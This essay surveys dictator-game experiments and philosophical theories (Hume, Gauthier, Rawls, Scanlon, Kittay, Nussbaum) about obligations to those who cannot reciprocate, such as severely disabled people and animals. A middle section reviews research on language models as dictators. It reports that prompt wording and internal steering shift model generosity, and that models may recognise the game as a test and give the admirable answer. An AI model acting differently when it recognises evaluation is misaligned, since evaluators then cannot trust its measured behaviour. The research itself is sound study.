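All these participants knew they were in an experiment. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tried to run the game on people who didn't know, at bus stops in Las Vegas. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* reports that one of their assistants stood nearby talking on the phone while another approached someone waiting alone. The second assistant explained that he was late for a ride to the airport and offered the person $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. In one condition he also suggested sharing them with the man on the phone. According to the abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, no one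 gave the stranger anything. For comparison, the researchers ran a version near the same casinos in which people knew they were in a study. Their account, quoted in the LessWrong post *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, says that people divided $20 in chips between two envelopes marked "KEEP" and "GIVE".

The striking bus-stop result comes from one setting, in which the stranger had no evident need and hadn't asked for anything. Field experiments do not always find less generosity than laboratories. In a Dutch city, about half of the people who received an envelope of money meant for somebody else returned it, and people from the same city behaved similarly in a laboratory. This experiment differs from the bus-stop one because the money belonged to someone else, while the chips were a gift to the person who received them.

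### A silenced recipient is not a helpless one

The rules of a dictator game stop the recipient from responding, but she could still reciprocate in other circumstances. She is typically another student at the same university, and if she and the dictator met the next day, she could lend him her notes or complain about him to her friends. Dictators may therefore behave as they normally do with people who can repay them.

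An evolved habit could work the same way. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) simulated agents who could never be certain whether they would meet a partner again. Selection favoured generosity even in encounters that looked like one-offs, because an agent usually lost more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off than by giving unnecessarily. Such agents would give in a dictator game even though their generosity evolved only because partners generally reciprocated.

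The recipient in a dictator game usually has no special need. If one of two students receives $10 by chance, neither has a better claim to it, and an equal split is an obvious way to treat them as equals. Curry and colleagues count such division of a disputed resource as one of their seven kinds of cooperation. A dictator who gives half may be applying a rule of cooperative fairness. He could not use that rule to decide what to do for a paralysed woman who needs far more than half of his time.

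Dictator games can also lead us to underestimate a person's moral concern. Someone who keeps all the chips at a bus stop might still sit up with a dying neighbour, because the neighbour needs him and the man on the phone does not. Mohamed Bzeek's choice in a dictator game would have been weak evidence of whether he would foster a blind and deaf child. Eckel and Grossman's game comes closer to testing concern for people in need, because the recipient is the Red Cross, which helps people in distress. But a charity differs from a student recipient in need, deservingness, size and reputation all at once.

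### Language models as dictators

Researchers now put the same choice to large language models, programs trained on human writing to generate text. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from different companies. They suspected that earlier results depended on small details of wording, so they wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each version to every model ten times. In the standard game, the model had $10 to divide between itself and another participant. They then varied the amount, the unit, and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before a user's message.

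Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people keep more than two thirds on average. When models did not split it equally, they mostly gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen was the exception and kept more for itself than the others.

How much some models gave depended heavily on the details of the setup. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, but the long prompt from DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous, including other companies' models. Gemini gave much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to become less so. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split however the researchers changed the task.

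Each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so any misreadings would have distorted the results. All eight were small or older models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, and the companies have since released much more capable ones. The experiment is better evidence that wording can change a model's apparent generosity than of how generous any current model is.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it 100 units to divide and calculated its average gift from the probabilities it assigned to different answers. With a neutral instruction, it gave 46.4%. When they told it that it was "a generous decision maker", it gave 49.1%, and when they replaced "generous" with "selfish", it gave 22.1%. Changing that one word had a larger effect than most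 of the changes experimenters have tried on people. The "generous" model gave only about half, so it seems to have treated generosity as equal division.

Zhang and colleagues looked for what differed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They chose 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish instructions. Some of these made the model more likely to produce words such as "split" and "equal", and others made "zero" or "minimal" more likely. The researchers then copied feature values recorded under one instruction into the model while it was following the other.

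These changes moved the gifts in the expected direction. The features with the largest effect are also more active when the model solves problems that need several steps of reasoning. Setting those features to their "selfish" values reduced the generous model's gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large random set of other candidate features. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the features help cause the model's gifts.

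They also built a general "steering" adjustment from these features and applied it in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to return. Without steering, the model invested 16.4% of its money. Steering towards generosity raised this to 43.2%, and towards selfishness lowered it to 2.8%. The same adjustment had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not just making the model's numbers larger.

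The same adjustment increased transfers in the trust game, where an investor can hope for a return, and in the dictator game, where the giver cannot. This suggests that the adjustment controls willingness to hand over money in general, so the result is not evidence that the model has a representation of concern for those who cannot repay that is separate from cooperation. Finding such a representation would require comparing recipients who differ only in whether they can repay, but Zhang and colleagues compared descriptions of the giver.

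Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that such reasoning made models' choices more consistent, and that without other instructions the models chose gambles by their expected winnings. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games, including the dictator game, and found that the reasoning models tended to be less cooperative. In a public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o shared its points 96% of the time, while its reasoning model o1 did so only 20%.

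Tak and colleagues induced sadness in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and it gave more in a dictator game, as sad people did in some studies. They induced emotions in two ways, by telling the model to take on a feeling and by altering its internal activity directly. Across their experiments, the first method often had exaggerated effects because the model reasoned about how a sad or frightened person ought to choose. A model can therefore reproduce a human pattern of giving by applying what people have written about emotions, so the pattern is weak evidence that the model responds to anyone's need.

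### Why a model's gift is hard to read

A person who gives away $3 in a dictator game goes home with $3 less, but a language model in these experiments has no account to hold the money and nothing to spend it on. Economists treat giving nothing as the selfish choice because they assume that the dictator wants money. Without that assumption, keeping all the money is no more selfish than giving it all away.

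People's answers to questions about imaginary money can be meaningful. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 people decide how to split £1. Some played for real money, some had a one in ten chance of being paid, and some knew the money was imaginary. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, although the imaginary gifts varied less from person to person. But researchers can trust the imaginary answers to this extent only because they can compare them with real ones. They can't make that comparison for a language model unless someone first gives it something to lose.

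People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3, which asked less as a seller than it would pay as a buyer. They suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress self-serving prices. If so, the same training could produce generous splits in dictator games without any concern for the recipient.

A model may also recognise the game, since its training text probably includes many descriptions of dictator experiments and discussions of what a fair person would do. It is then like a participant who has read about the experiment, knows that the researcher is studying generosity, and gives up nothing by choosing the admirable answer. The bus-stop experiment suggests that people can behave very differently when they do not know they are being studied.

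It is also unclear whose money the model is dividing. An assistant that shares its user's money with a stranger is being generous at the user's expense. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to judge how appropriate it was for a person, or a language model to which a person had delegated the choice, to split £10 in various ways. They paid a bonus to participants who guessed the most common judgment, so that answers would reflect shared norms more than private opinions. People judged the splits somewhat less appropriate overall when the model made them, though the most common answer did not change. A model trained to satisfy such expectations could learn to split money equally, regardless of what it would do with its own resources.

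A model's behaviour still matters. If a company lets an AI system manage a relief budget, the people who depend on that budget will care how the system divides the money, whatever explains the choice. But a model's answer about an imaginary $10 is a poor guide to how it would divide a real budget when writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" changes how much it gives.

### A test that varies only the ability to repay

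A better experiment would keep the recipient's need and the helper's loss the same, and change only whether the recipient could ever repay. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can leave someone unable to move or speak for weeks, after which most patients recover much of their strength. A brainstem stroke can leave someone in a very similar state permanently. Suppose both patients will be in pain tonight, and a participant can spend $20 of her own money on treatment that relieves it until morning. Because the relief is so short, the patients' different prognoses don't change how much it helps them.

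Half of the participants would read about a patient who will recover, and the other half about one who will not. Within each group, half would know that the patient will learn who helped, and the other half would know that nobody will find out. The patients and the treatment would have to be real to avoid deceiving participants. The table shows how much help to expect under each of four motives.

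| Helper's motive | Will recover, learns who helped | Will recover, never learns | Will not recover, learns who helped | Will not recover, never learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope of repayment | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Habit formed with able partners | High | High | Low | Low |
| Wish to be well thought of by the patient | High | Low | High | Low |
| Concern for the patient's pain | High | High | High | High |

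Standard dictator games correspond to the second column, where an able recipient never learns who gave. Habit and concern both predict a gift there, so the result cannot separate them. Of the four motives, only concern predicts help in the last column, where the recipient will never recover and never know, so that case can separate concern from habit.

Participants in this design may feel sorrier for the patient who will not recover, or think the other one more worth helping, so a separate group should rate how much the treatment would do for each. Some people with brainstem strokes can communicate by moving their eyes, so they may be able to thank a helper, advise her or recommend her to others. The experimenters would have to choose patients who have lost even that ability. They could also vary whether outsiders learn of the help, since a person may help the helpless to impress observers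 who can reciprocate.

Such an experiment would need many more people than List's groups of about 50, because a small study could miss a real difference in how much people help the two patients. If the amounts people give have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual significance level. They would need about 2,450 in each group to detect a 2-point difference.

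The same comparison would help with language models. A researcher could give a model a task and a budget of 100 units to complete it, so that spending 10 units on a patient would visibly reduce the model's chance of success. In some versions, the patient could later supply information useful for the task, and in others the patient could not. The researcher would repeat each version in many wordings and look only at the difference in how much the model gave the two patients. If the model gave each patient 8 units under one wording and 3 under another, the wording would have changed its generosity but not its preference between them.

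Even then, the loss would fall on whoever set the task, so a model might refuse to help out of loyalty to its user, or help because it is careless with the user's resources. The model might also recognise the scenario as a test. Researchers could reduce this problem by placing the choice inside a long, ordinary assignment, as Winking and Mizer placed theirs in a wait for a bus.

### Experiments that come close

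Stephen Leider, Markus Möbius and colleagues (2009) varied the prospect of repayment while keeping the recipient the same. Harvard students divided money with friends and with strangers, and in some cases the recipient would find out who had made the decision. Students gave friends 52% more than strangers even when the friend would never know who had decided. The prospect of future dealings added another 24%, but only when the gift was worth more to the recipient than what the giver gave up. Concern for the friend therefore seemed to matter more than hope of repayment. However, every recipient was a student who could return a favor, and friendship usually develops between people who do things for each other.

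Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) used recipients that could never repay anyone. Participants chose between taking €10 and having a healthy young mouse gassed, or giving up the money and letting the mouse live out its life of about two years. The mice came from a laboratory that didn't need them and would otherwise have killed them. When participants decided alone, about 54% gave up the €10 to save a mouse they would never see.

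Refusing money to spare a mouse is better evidence of concern for a non-reciprocator than any gift to a fellow student, because the money was real and the mouse could offer nothing. But participants knew they were in an experiment. They also had to cause a death to be paid, and people may refuse to harm an animal they would not spend money to help. When two people had to agree on a price for the mouse's life, as in a market, about 72% were willing to let it die for €10 or less. The experiment also had no matched recipient that could repay, so it cannot show whether the ability to repay would have made a difference.

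Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2022) came closer to matching recipients by asking whom people would save when a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, or when the animal had greater ones. Most people still chose the human, and they gave priority even to humans who lacked such abilities, because they were human. Since people did not rank the two by ability alone, this counts against the idea that they value others only for what they could contribute. All else being equal, though, people gave more weight to individuals with greater mental abilities. Participants in these studies also gave up nothing by choosing.

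In a 2025 study by Monika Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, language models answered similar questions differently from people. The models showed no preference for either species when a human and an animal had equal abilities, and they tended to choose the animal when it was more capable. If the researchers' tentative interpretation of these choices is right, the models gave less priority to humans with severe cognitive disabilities than most people do, although similar models commonly split money equally with a stranger in a dictator game.

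## How social contract theories treat those outside the bargain

Experiments can measure how much people will give to someone who cannot repay them, but they cannot establish whether people owe that person anything. Social contract theories base what people owe each other on the rules they would agree to live under, and several of these theories leave out anyone who has nothing to offer or withhold.

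### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume did not think governments rested on a contract, but he gave a clear early statement of the problem. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a rational species living among us but too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

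Hume believed that rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful. If food and clothing were so plentiful that nobody needed to divide them, property would serve no purpose and nobody would have a duty to respect it. He thought extreme inequality of power had the same effect, since the stronger side can take what it likes without inconvenience.

The creatures would still have some moral protection, because humanity in Hume's sense does not depend on getting anything back. A master who beat one would be acting badly, but the creature could not demand better treatment as its right. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures, being rational, could resent their inferior position. So Hume excludes them because their resentment cannot hurt us, even though they may have good reason for it.

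Hume says that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position with regard to American Indians, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. The example shows a danger in his view, because if justice depends on relative power, the stronger side has a reason to exaggerate its advantage.

### Gauthier's morality of mutual advantage

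The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar result in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which justifies morality by mutual advantage. He asks which limits on their own behaviour people would accept if they took no interest in one another's welfare. To anyone tempted to cheat, he replies that people can often tell whom to trust. As with reputation in indirect reciprocity, cheating leaves people worse off if honest people recognise them often enough and refuse to deal with them.

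A morality tied to mutual benefit gives nobody a reason to avoid harming someone who could never be a partner in cooperation. Gauthier acknowledges this and accepts that animals and people severely disabled from birth fall outside such a morality. He treats old people differently because they earned their care by working earlier. He also holds that bargainers must not start by making one another worse off, but this rule protects only those they could gain from cooperating with.

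His view has a serious argument behind it. As Moore points out, nobody disputes that self-interest can motivate people, so it is easy to explain why we would follow moral rules that further our interests. Suppose a village asks everyone for a small contribution to the care of a woman paralysed from birth, and a villager who feels nothing for her asks why he should contribute. Telling him that she is in pain will not move him. The village can show him that he gains from a rule against theft, but not that he gains from a rule requiring this contribution. If everyone must have a self-interested reason to follow moral rules, those rules can require only what is mutually advantageous.

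Gauthier's theory permits kindness, so villagers who care about the woman can look after her and agree to share the work. It also implies that prejudice is wrong when it keeps able people out of cooperation, since everyone could gain by including them.

But if nobody in the village cared about her, Gauthier would have to say that leaving her to die did her no injustice. Many people will be more confident that this is wrong than that moral reasons must appeal to self-interest. The theory also protects people inside the agreement less securely than it seems to, because the farmer no longer had a reason to bargain with his labourer once he bought a better machine.

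### Rawls and the fully cooperating citizen

John Rawls tried to keep bargaining power from influencing the agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined parties choosing principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, sex, talents and social position. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle", which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

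Rawls's veil does not hide disability as it hides other undeserved traits, though nobody deserves to be born disabled. He stipulated that the parties represent "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He wanted to settle the terms of cooperation among such people first, so he put severe and permanent disability aside.

Rawls took it as obvious that we have a duty to all human beings "however severely handicapped". Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, points out that he did not say whether this was a duty of justice. She shows that although he wrote as though he were postponing only health care, his assumption that everyone can cooperate also excludes people who cannot from the division of income and wealth.

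Suppose arrangement A gives the poorest workers 50 and people who cannot work 10, while arrangement B gives the same groups 48 and 40. Rawls's parties, who choose behind a veil of ignorance, prefer the arrangement in which the worst position is better. If they know that they represent workers, they compare 50 with 48 and choose A. If they might represent anybody, they compare 10 with 40 and choose B. Their concern for people who cannot work therefore depends on the veil hiding whether they represent workers.

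In Rawls's theory, animals are not owed justice because they lack two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and revise a view of what makes life good. He thought cruelty to them was wrong because it violates duties of compassion and humanity, which his theory does not cover. Hume took a similar view of creatures too weak to resist us.

Rawls gave future people more protection. His parties all belong to one generation but do not know which. This alone would not make them save for later generations, because nothing they choose can change whether earlier generations saved. In 1971 Rawls therefore assumed that they cared about their descendants, as if each were the head of a family line. He later asked them instead to choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Under his "just savings principle", each generation saves enough to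 help build and preserve just institutions. Once these are secure, people need only maintain them.

Rawls's later version would forbid burying toxic waste in cheap drums, which Heath's chain of support between generations did not reliably prevent. A party who did not know when she would live would want earlier generations to give up a saving of 1 to spare her a loss of 20. But those who store the waste safely get nothing from the people they protect, so the rule follows from a requirement Rawls built into the choice, that generations be treated fairly.

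### Scanlon's trustees

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in a 1982 essay and in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong, roughly, if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. There is no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are when they judge a principle, but they are looking for principles that others with the same aim could also accept. They want to justify themselves to one another, which is a different motive from wanting to gain by cooperating.

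Because some people cannot understand a principle and so cannot reject it, Scanlon imagined a trustee who considers what such a person could reasonably reject if she were able to think about it. He held that being born to human parents is a strong reason to give such a person the same status as other people. He was less sure about animals. He considered giving them trustees too, but he also thought that an animal's pain could give us a strong reason not to hurt it even if we did not owe it a justification.

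In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers objects to having some of the contracting agents represent animals. Contract theories are supposed to explain morality as the rules rational agents would agree on. He argues that having some of those agents speak for animals turns morality into the rules agents would choose if they already believed animals mattered.

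He also thinks animal lovers cannot reject a rule just because they care about animals. Other people care as deeply about how everyone dresses or worships, and if such feelings were enough to reject a rule, nobody could agree on any rules. By the same reasoning, a stranger's affection for a disabled woman would not be enough to give her moral status.

### The exclusion argument

The case against including those who cannot reciprocate has five premises.

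1. Justice requires only what the parties to a suitable agreement would accept.
2. The parties represent only those who can reciprocate.
3. The parties accept only rules that benefit those they represent.
4. Rules that protect non-reciprocators bring no benefit to those who can reciprocate.
5. Some disabled people, nearly all animals and all future people are non-reciprocators.

Under contractarian theories, justice requires no protection for those outside the bargain. Eggers notes that modern contractarians such as Gauthier treat the agreement as purely hypothetical, so nobody actually consents to it. The argument therefore does not depend on anyone's inability to sign a contract.

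To test the replies, suppose that Nora, who is 40, has had a profound cognitive disability since birth. She cannot speak, follow a rule or recognise her carers, but she feels pain and is calmer when she is warm. *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (McMahan 1996) discusses people born with impairments so severe that they lack self-consciousness and hardly respond to anyone. Nora has no living relatives and lives in a state home, which the government could save money by closing. Gauthier accepts the argument, so on his view closing the home would do Nora no injustice.

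### Protecting Nora for other people's benefit

Lawrence Becker rejects the fourth premise because people who can reciprocate may benefit from rules that protect those who cannot. In *Reciprocity, Justice, and Disability* (2005), he imagines a "tough crowd" of selfish, hard-bargaining contractors. He thinks even they would accept a broad form of reciprocity that provides for disabled people, because they know that they and the people they love are vulnerable.

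An adult who fears only for himself has no reason to protect people disabled from birth, because he can't become one of them. But he could have a disabled child who outlives him. Suppose guaranteeing care for such orphans takes 1 unit of welfare from each contractor. A prospective parent who has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving such a child, and who values the child's safety at 1,000 units, can expect a benefit of 2 units. That is more than he loses, so he would accept the rule, and it would protect these orphans.

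Someone who will never have children gains nothing from this rule and would accept it only as part of a larger deal. A parent's reason for accepting it also comes from love for his child. Cooperation lets parents pool the risk, but it does not explain why they care about a child who can give nothing back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) doubts that the tough crowd would be as generous as Becker expects. Becker wants health to include the psychological capacities needed for active rational agency, but the crowd might care only about physical survival and comfort. A promise limited to these would fail many disabled people, though it would cover much of what Nora needs.

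In an earlier book, *Reciprocity* (1986), Becker treats reciprocity as a virtue that also supports obligations to future generations. A person with this virtue might leave something to her successors because her predecessors left something to her. She gains nothing by doing so, so the argument does not rest on mutual advantage.

Carruthers also rejects the fourth premise, but only for human beings. There is no sharp line between people who can reason and people who cannot, so he fears that a rule denying rights to some would encourage abuses against others. People also love their children whatever the children's abilities, and could not live with a rule that left them unprotected. He concludes that contractors should give every human being the same basic rights.

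Nora would then have a right to life although nobody loves her. Bishop Galen's sermon against the Nazi killings gave a similar warning. Yet many societies permitted infanticide without going on to kill people of every kind. Carruthers replies that they relied on custom and religion, whereas modern people expect to be able to defend their rules in open debate. Even if he is right, the argument protects Nora because excluding her would endanger others. If people could reliably prevent the abuse from spreading, that reason to protect her would disappear.

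Carruthers argues that people have only indirect duties toward animals. Hurting a dog may wrong its owner, or people who would be distressed by its suffering. These duties give little protection to animals on farms that the public never sees. Carruthers considers an astronaut who will never have contact with other people again and throws darts at her cat for fun. He agrees that this is wrong and that indirect duties of this kind cannot explain why.

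In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) object to treating a contract as a bargain, an idea they trace to nineteenth-century law, which required each side to receive something in exchange. They describe social contracting as a way of building trust, so they reject the third premise, in which parties accept only what benefits their own side. They also question the fifth premise, because disabled people who cannot bargain can still trust others and so help create a climate of trust that benefits the whole society.

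This reply works well for many people with cognitive disabilities. It is less clear that Nora trusts anyone, and the people McMahan describes probably cannot. Other citizens might trust the state more if they saw it look after her, but the state's conduct would then be producing that trust, and the state could mistreat her in secret without losing any of it. And if simple trust counts as a contribution, a dog that trusts its owner contributes too.

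### Giving Nora a representative

Stark rejects the second premise, Rawls's assumption of full cooperation, but only after the parties have chosen their basic principles. She keeps it until then so that the difference principle can reward people for what they contribute. At the next stage, imaginary delegates write a constitution. They must consider that they might be too disabled to cooperate, so they guarantee a minimum that covers needs such as food, shelter and transport. Some of them act as trustees for people who, like Nora, lack the two moral powers.

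Stark's proposal gives Nora a constitutional right to a minimum level of support, but that minimum cannot rise so far that it makes the poorest workers worse off. The proposal would forbid raising Nora's share from 10 to 40 if that lowered theirs from 50 to 48. It also does not address health care.

In a later article, *Respecting Human Dignity*, Stark describes a tension between two liberal commitments. Society owes rational agents a justification for its principles, but it owes justice even to people who cannot understand one. Nora therefore has a trustee because Stark already counts her among those owed justice, not because society has a duty to justify its principles.

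According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christie Hartley interprets cooperation broadly enough to include most people with significant physical disabilities, which challenges the fifth premise. She also thinks that representatives can build trust on behalf of people with severe intellectual disabilities, even if those people cannot take part themselves. Only the second proposal helps Nora. If Nora gets a representative without contributing anything, Hartley must also reject the second premise.

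Mark Rowlands would also hide the parties' species from them. He argues that nobody deserves the advantages of a trait they did nothing to earn. Since nobody earns the ability to reason, the veil should also hide whether the parties have it. The parties would then protect Nora, and pigs and oxen for the same reason. Svolba replies in *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* (2016) that Rawls is not committed to the principle about unearned traits. Rowlands could still defend the principle, but he would need an argument that does not depend on Rawls's authority.

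Carruthers thinks that if animals can have representatives, plants, mountains and old buildings could too. Rowlands has a good answer, because a party who might turn out to be a mountain has nothing to fear. A harder problem is how much the parties would demand. If they judged a society by how its worst-off member fares, they might have to design its rules around a caged hen.

### Whether the contract does the work

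Becker and Carruthers come closest to deriving Nora's protection from the interests of people who can cooperate. Her protection therefore depends on facts about those people, such as whether they expect to have children or fear abuse. Stark, Rowlands and Scanlon protect her more directly, by deciding that someone must speak for her. But the gains from cooperation cannot explain that decision, because no one in their theories gains from cooperating with her.

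Carruthers calls such a decision arbitrary when it brings in animals. But Rawls also made a moral judgment when he hid people's talents from the parties, since talented people would gain by using their talents to bargain. Someone who accepts that judgment cannot reject a trustee for Nora merely because self-interested bargainers would not appoint one. Gauthier can reject the trustee on that ground, but he then has to accept the result for Nora.

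A contract theory can still be useful if it assumes concern for someone who cannot reciprocate. Once that person is represented in the imagined agreement, the agreement can help settle how much support they should get and who should pay for it. Cai (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice*, argues that theorists seem forced to exclude disabled people because they confuse two roles of reciprocity. One might hold, for example, that reciprocity governs how workers divide what they produce, but not who has a claim to support.

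Henry Richardson proposed dropping Rawls's assumption that nobody has a severe and permanent disability. Nussbaum agreed that this largely avoids the exclusion, but said that without reciprocity and roughly equal powers, the theory is no longer a contract theory. She and Eva Kittay prefer to begin with human need and dependence, so that Nora has a claim before anyone asks what she can contribute.

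## Care ethics and the capabilities approach

Care ethics and the capabilities approach both base a person's claims on what she needs, not on what she can offer in exchange. Care ethicists begin with the relationship between someone who needs help and the person who gives it, while capability theorists begin with a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be.

### Care as a relationship

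Care ethics grew out of a dispute in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had described moral development as progress towards impartial principles, and women seemed to lag behind men on his scale. Carol Gilligan replied in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that many women reasoned differently, not worse, by asking who would be hurt and which relationships would break. Other researchers have questioned her methods. Her findings also could not show that this is a good way to reason. Few people would say, for example, that a woman ought to stay with a violent husband to preserve the relationship.

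Philosophers therefore had to work out which relationships matter and why. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings described care as something two people complete. The carer attends to the other person's situation and acts for that person's sake, and the other person responds, if only by smiling or relaxing. Noddings thought the duty to care depends partly on whether a relationship can grow and become more reciprocal, though she did not regard the response as compensation for the carer. She concluded that we have no duty to care for starving children whom our care cannot reach. By this standard Nora, who is calmer when she is warm but does not recognise her carers, has a weak claim to care, and people who will be born two centuries from now have none. In later work Noddings gave more weight to "caring about" distant people, which can lead citizens to support institutions that look after them.

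Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), treats care as a more basic value than justice. She argues that families can care for their members without much justice, but that nobody would survive infancy to demand justice without care. This shows that a just society depends on care, but not that care should take priority when the two conflict, since societies also depend on food and nobody concludes that farming is a more basic value than justice.

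### Kittay on those who do the caring

Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy, seizures and a severe intellectual disability. She cannot speak and needs help to walk. She loves music, bathing and affection. Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999, second edition 2020) starts from the care of people like Sesha and criticizes theories that treat society as an association of free and equal adults.

Everyone depends on others in infancy, and most people do again in illness or old age. Whoever looks after them has less time to provide for herself, so she comes to depend on a husband, an employer or the state. Suppose a woman could earn 30 by working full time and needs 20 to live on. If caring for a disabled child takes two thirds of her time, she earns 10, and someone else must supply the other 10, not counting the child's needs. She also has little bargaining power, because the child would be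 the first to suffer if she walked out. Kittay describes such a carer as bearing the burdens of more than one person and receiving the benefits of less than one.

Kittay argues that a theory of independent equals leaves out both the child and the carer. It leaves out the child because he cannot cooperate on equal terms, and the carer because theorists take her work for granted. Yet other adults can seem independent only because someone looks after their children and parents.

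Kittay's remedy is a principle she calls "doulia", after the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Under this principle, society should support carers so that they can meet a dependent's needs without sacrificing their own. In the example, the public would supply the missing 10. Kittay proposes paying people who care for dependents at home, whatever their income. Los Angeles County made similar payments to Mohamed Bzeek, though they hardly met Kittay's standard.

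Doulia restores reciprocity for the carer without requiring anything from Sesha, much like the arrangements in which A helps B and C repays A. But under doulia, C has a different reason to repay A. A villager who feeds the sick so that he will be fed later would lose by refusing, whereas a healthy adult might lose nothing by refusing to support carers. Kittay thinks the healthy adult owes this support anyway, because he too is "some mother's child" and survived only because someone thought him worth looking after.

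Doulia by itself does not establish that Sesha has a claim. A man who spent all his time on rare orchids would also run short of money, but few people would think others had to support him. Society owes something to Sesha's carers because their work matters, and their work matters because she does. Kittay argues that if I was worth caring for, so is Sesha. That follows if my mother looked after me for my own sake, but not if she did it because I would one day be useful.

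Alasdair MacIntyre makes a related argument in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). People learn to reason for themselves only because others feed, protect and teach them for years. To flourish, he writes, they need both the virtues of independent reasoners and the virtues that let them acknowledge their dependence. They acquire both in relationships of giving and receiving, where they often receive from one person and give to another, without working out in advance how much they owe. Heath's workers, by contrast, support the old on condition that others will support them later. MacIntyre adds that relationships of giving and receiving usually also involve hierarchies of power, which can stop people from getting what they need.

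### Nussbaum's list

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories merge two questions: who frames a society's principles, and for whom they frame them. A summary on the blog Tafacorian Thoughts (2020) lists this as the first of her three main criticisms. In a bargain for mutual advantage, the bargainers choose principles for themselves, so the two groups are the same. But they can differ, as when adults write child labour laws to protect children. Similarly, only people who can reason can frame a constitution, but they can frame it for Nora as well as for themselves.

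Stark and Scanlon also separate the two questions by proposing trustees. Nussbaum goes further by starting with what each person is entitled to and judging any procedure by whether it secures those entitlements. Under this approach, Nora has a claim whether or not anyone appoints a trustee for her.

Nussbaum states these entitlements as capabilities, a term she shares with the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A woman in a wheelchair needs more money than a woman who can walk to get around equally well, and she also needs ramps and accessible buses that no family could build alone. A theory that ranks people by income and wealth, as Rawls's does, will count her as well off if she is rich, even if she cannot leave her house.

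Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. A just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each, and a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Adults may choose not to use a capability. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to eat well.

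The threshold is the level a person needs for a life "worthy of the dignity of the human being", a phrase of Nussbaum's quoted in The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007). Kant had located dignity in the capacity for morality, which he separated from our animal nature. In a 2001 essay on *Love's Labor* in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum objects that human dignity belongs to a mortal and vulnerable kind of animal. She writes that a being that needed nothing could not have our kind of dignity, just as a diamond could not have the beauty of a cherry tree in bloom. Sesha's dignity is therefore not reduced by her need to be washed and dressed.

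In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum develops the capabilities approach for all sentient animals, with a different list of capabilities for each species. An animal suffers injustice when someone wrongfully thwarts its significant striving, on purpose or through negligence, according to the definition quoted in *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* (The New Atlantis). A farmer who leaves an ox to starve once it can no longer pull a plough does it an injustice, but a rockfall that traps it does not. *The right to strive in a changing world* (Jamieson, 2023) explains that Nussbaum thinks animals have "imperfect rights", which they hold against humanity as a whole rather than any particular person. She wants courts to be able to enforce these rights, but until a law names someone who must act, each person can leave it to others to help the ox.

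### Sesha's case under both theories

Under both theories, society owes Sesha good care. Someone has to wash, feed and dress her, and because she cannot say where she hurts, her carers have to know her well enough to notice when she is ill. Under either theory, a government could not justify closing her home on the grounds that she produces nothing.

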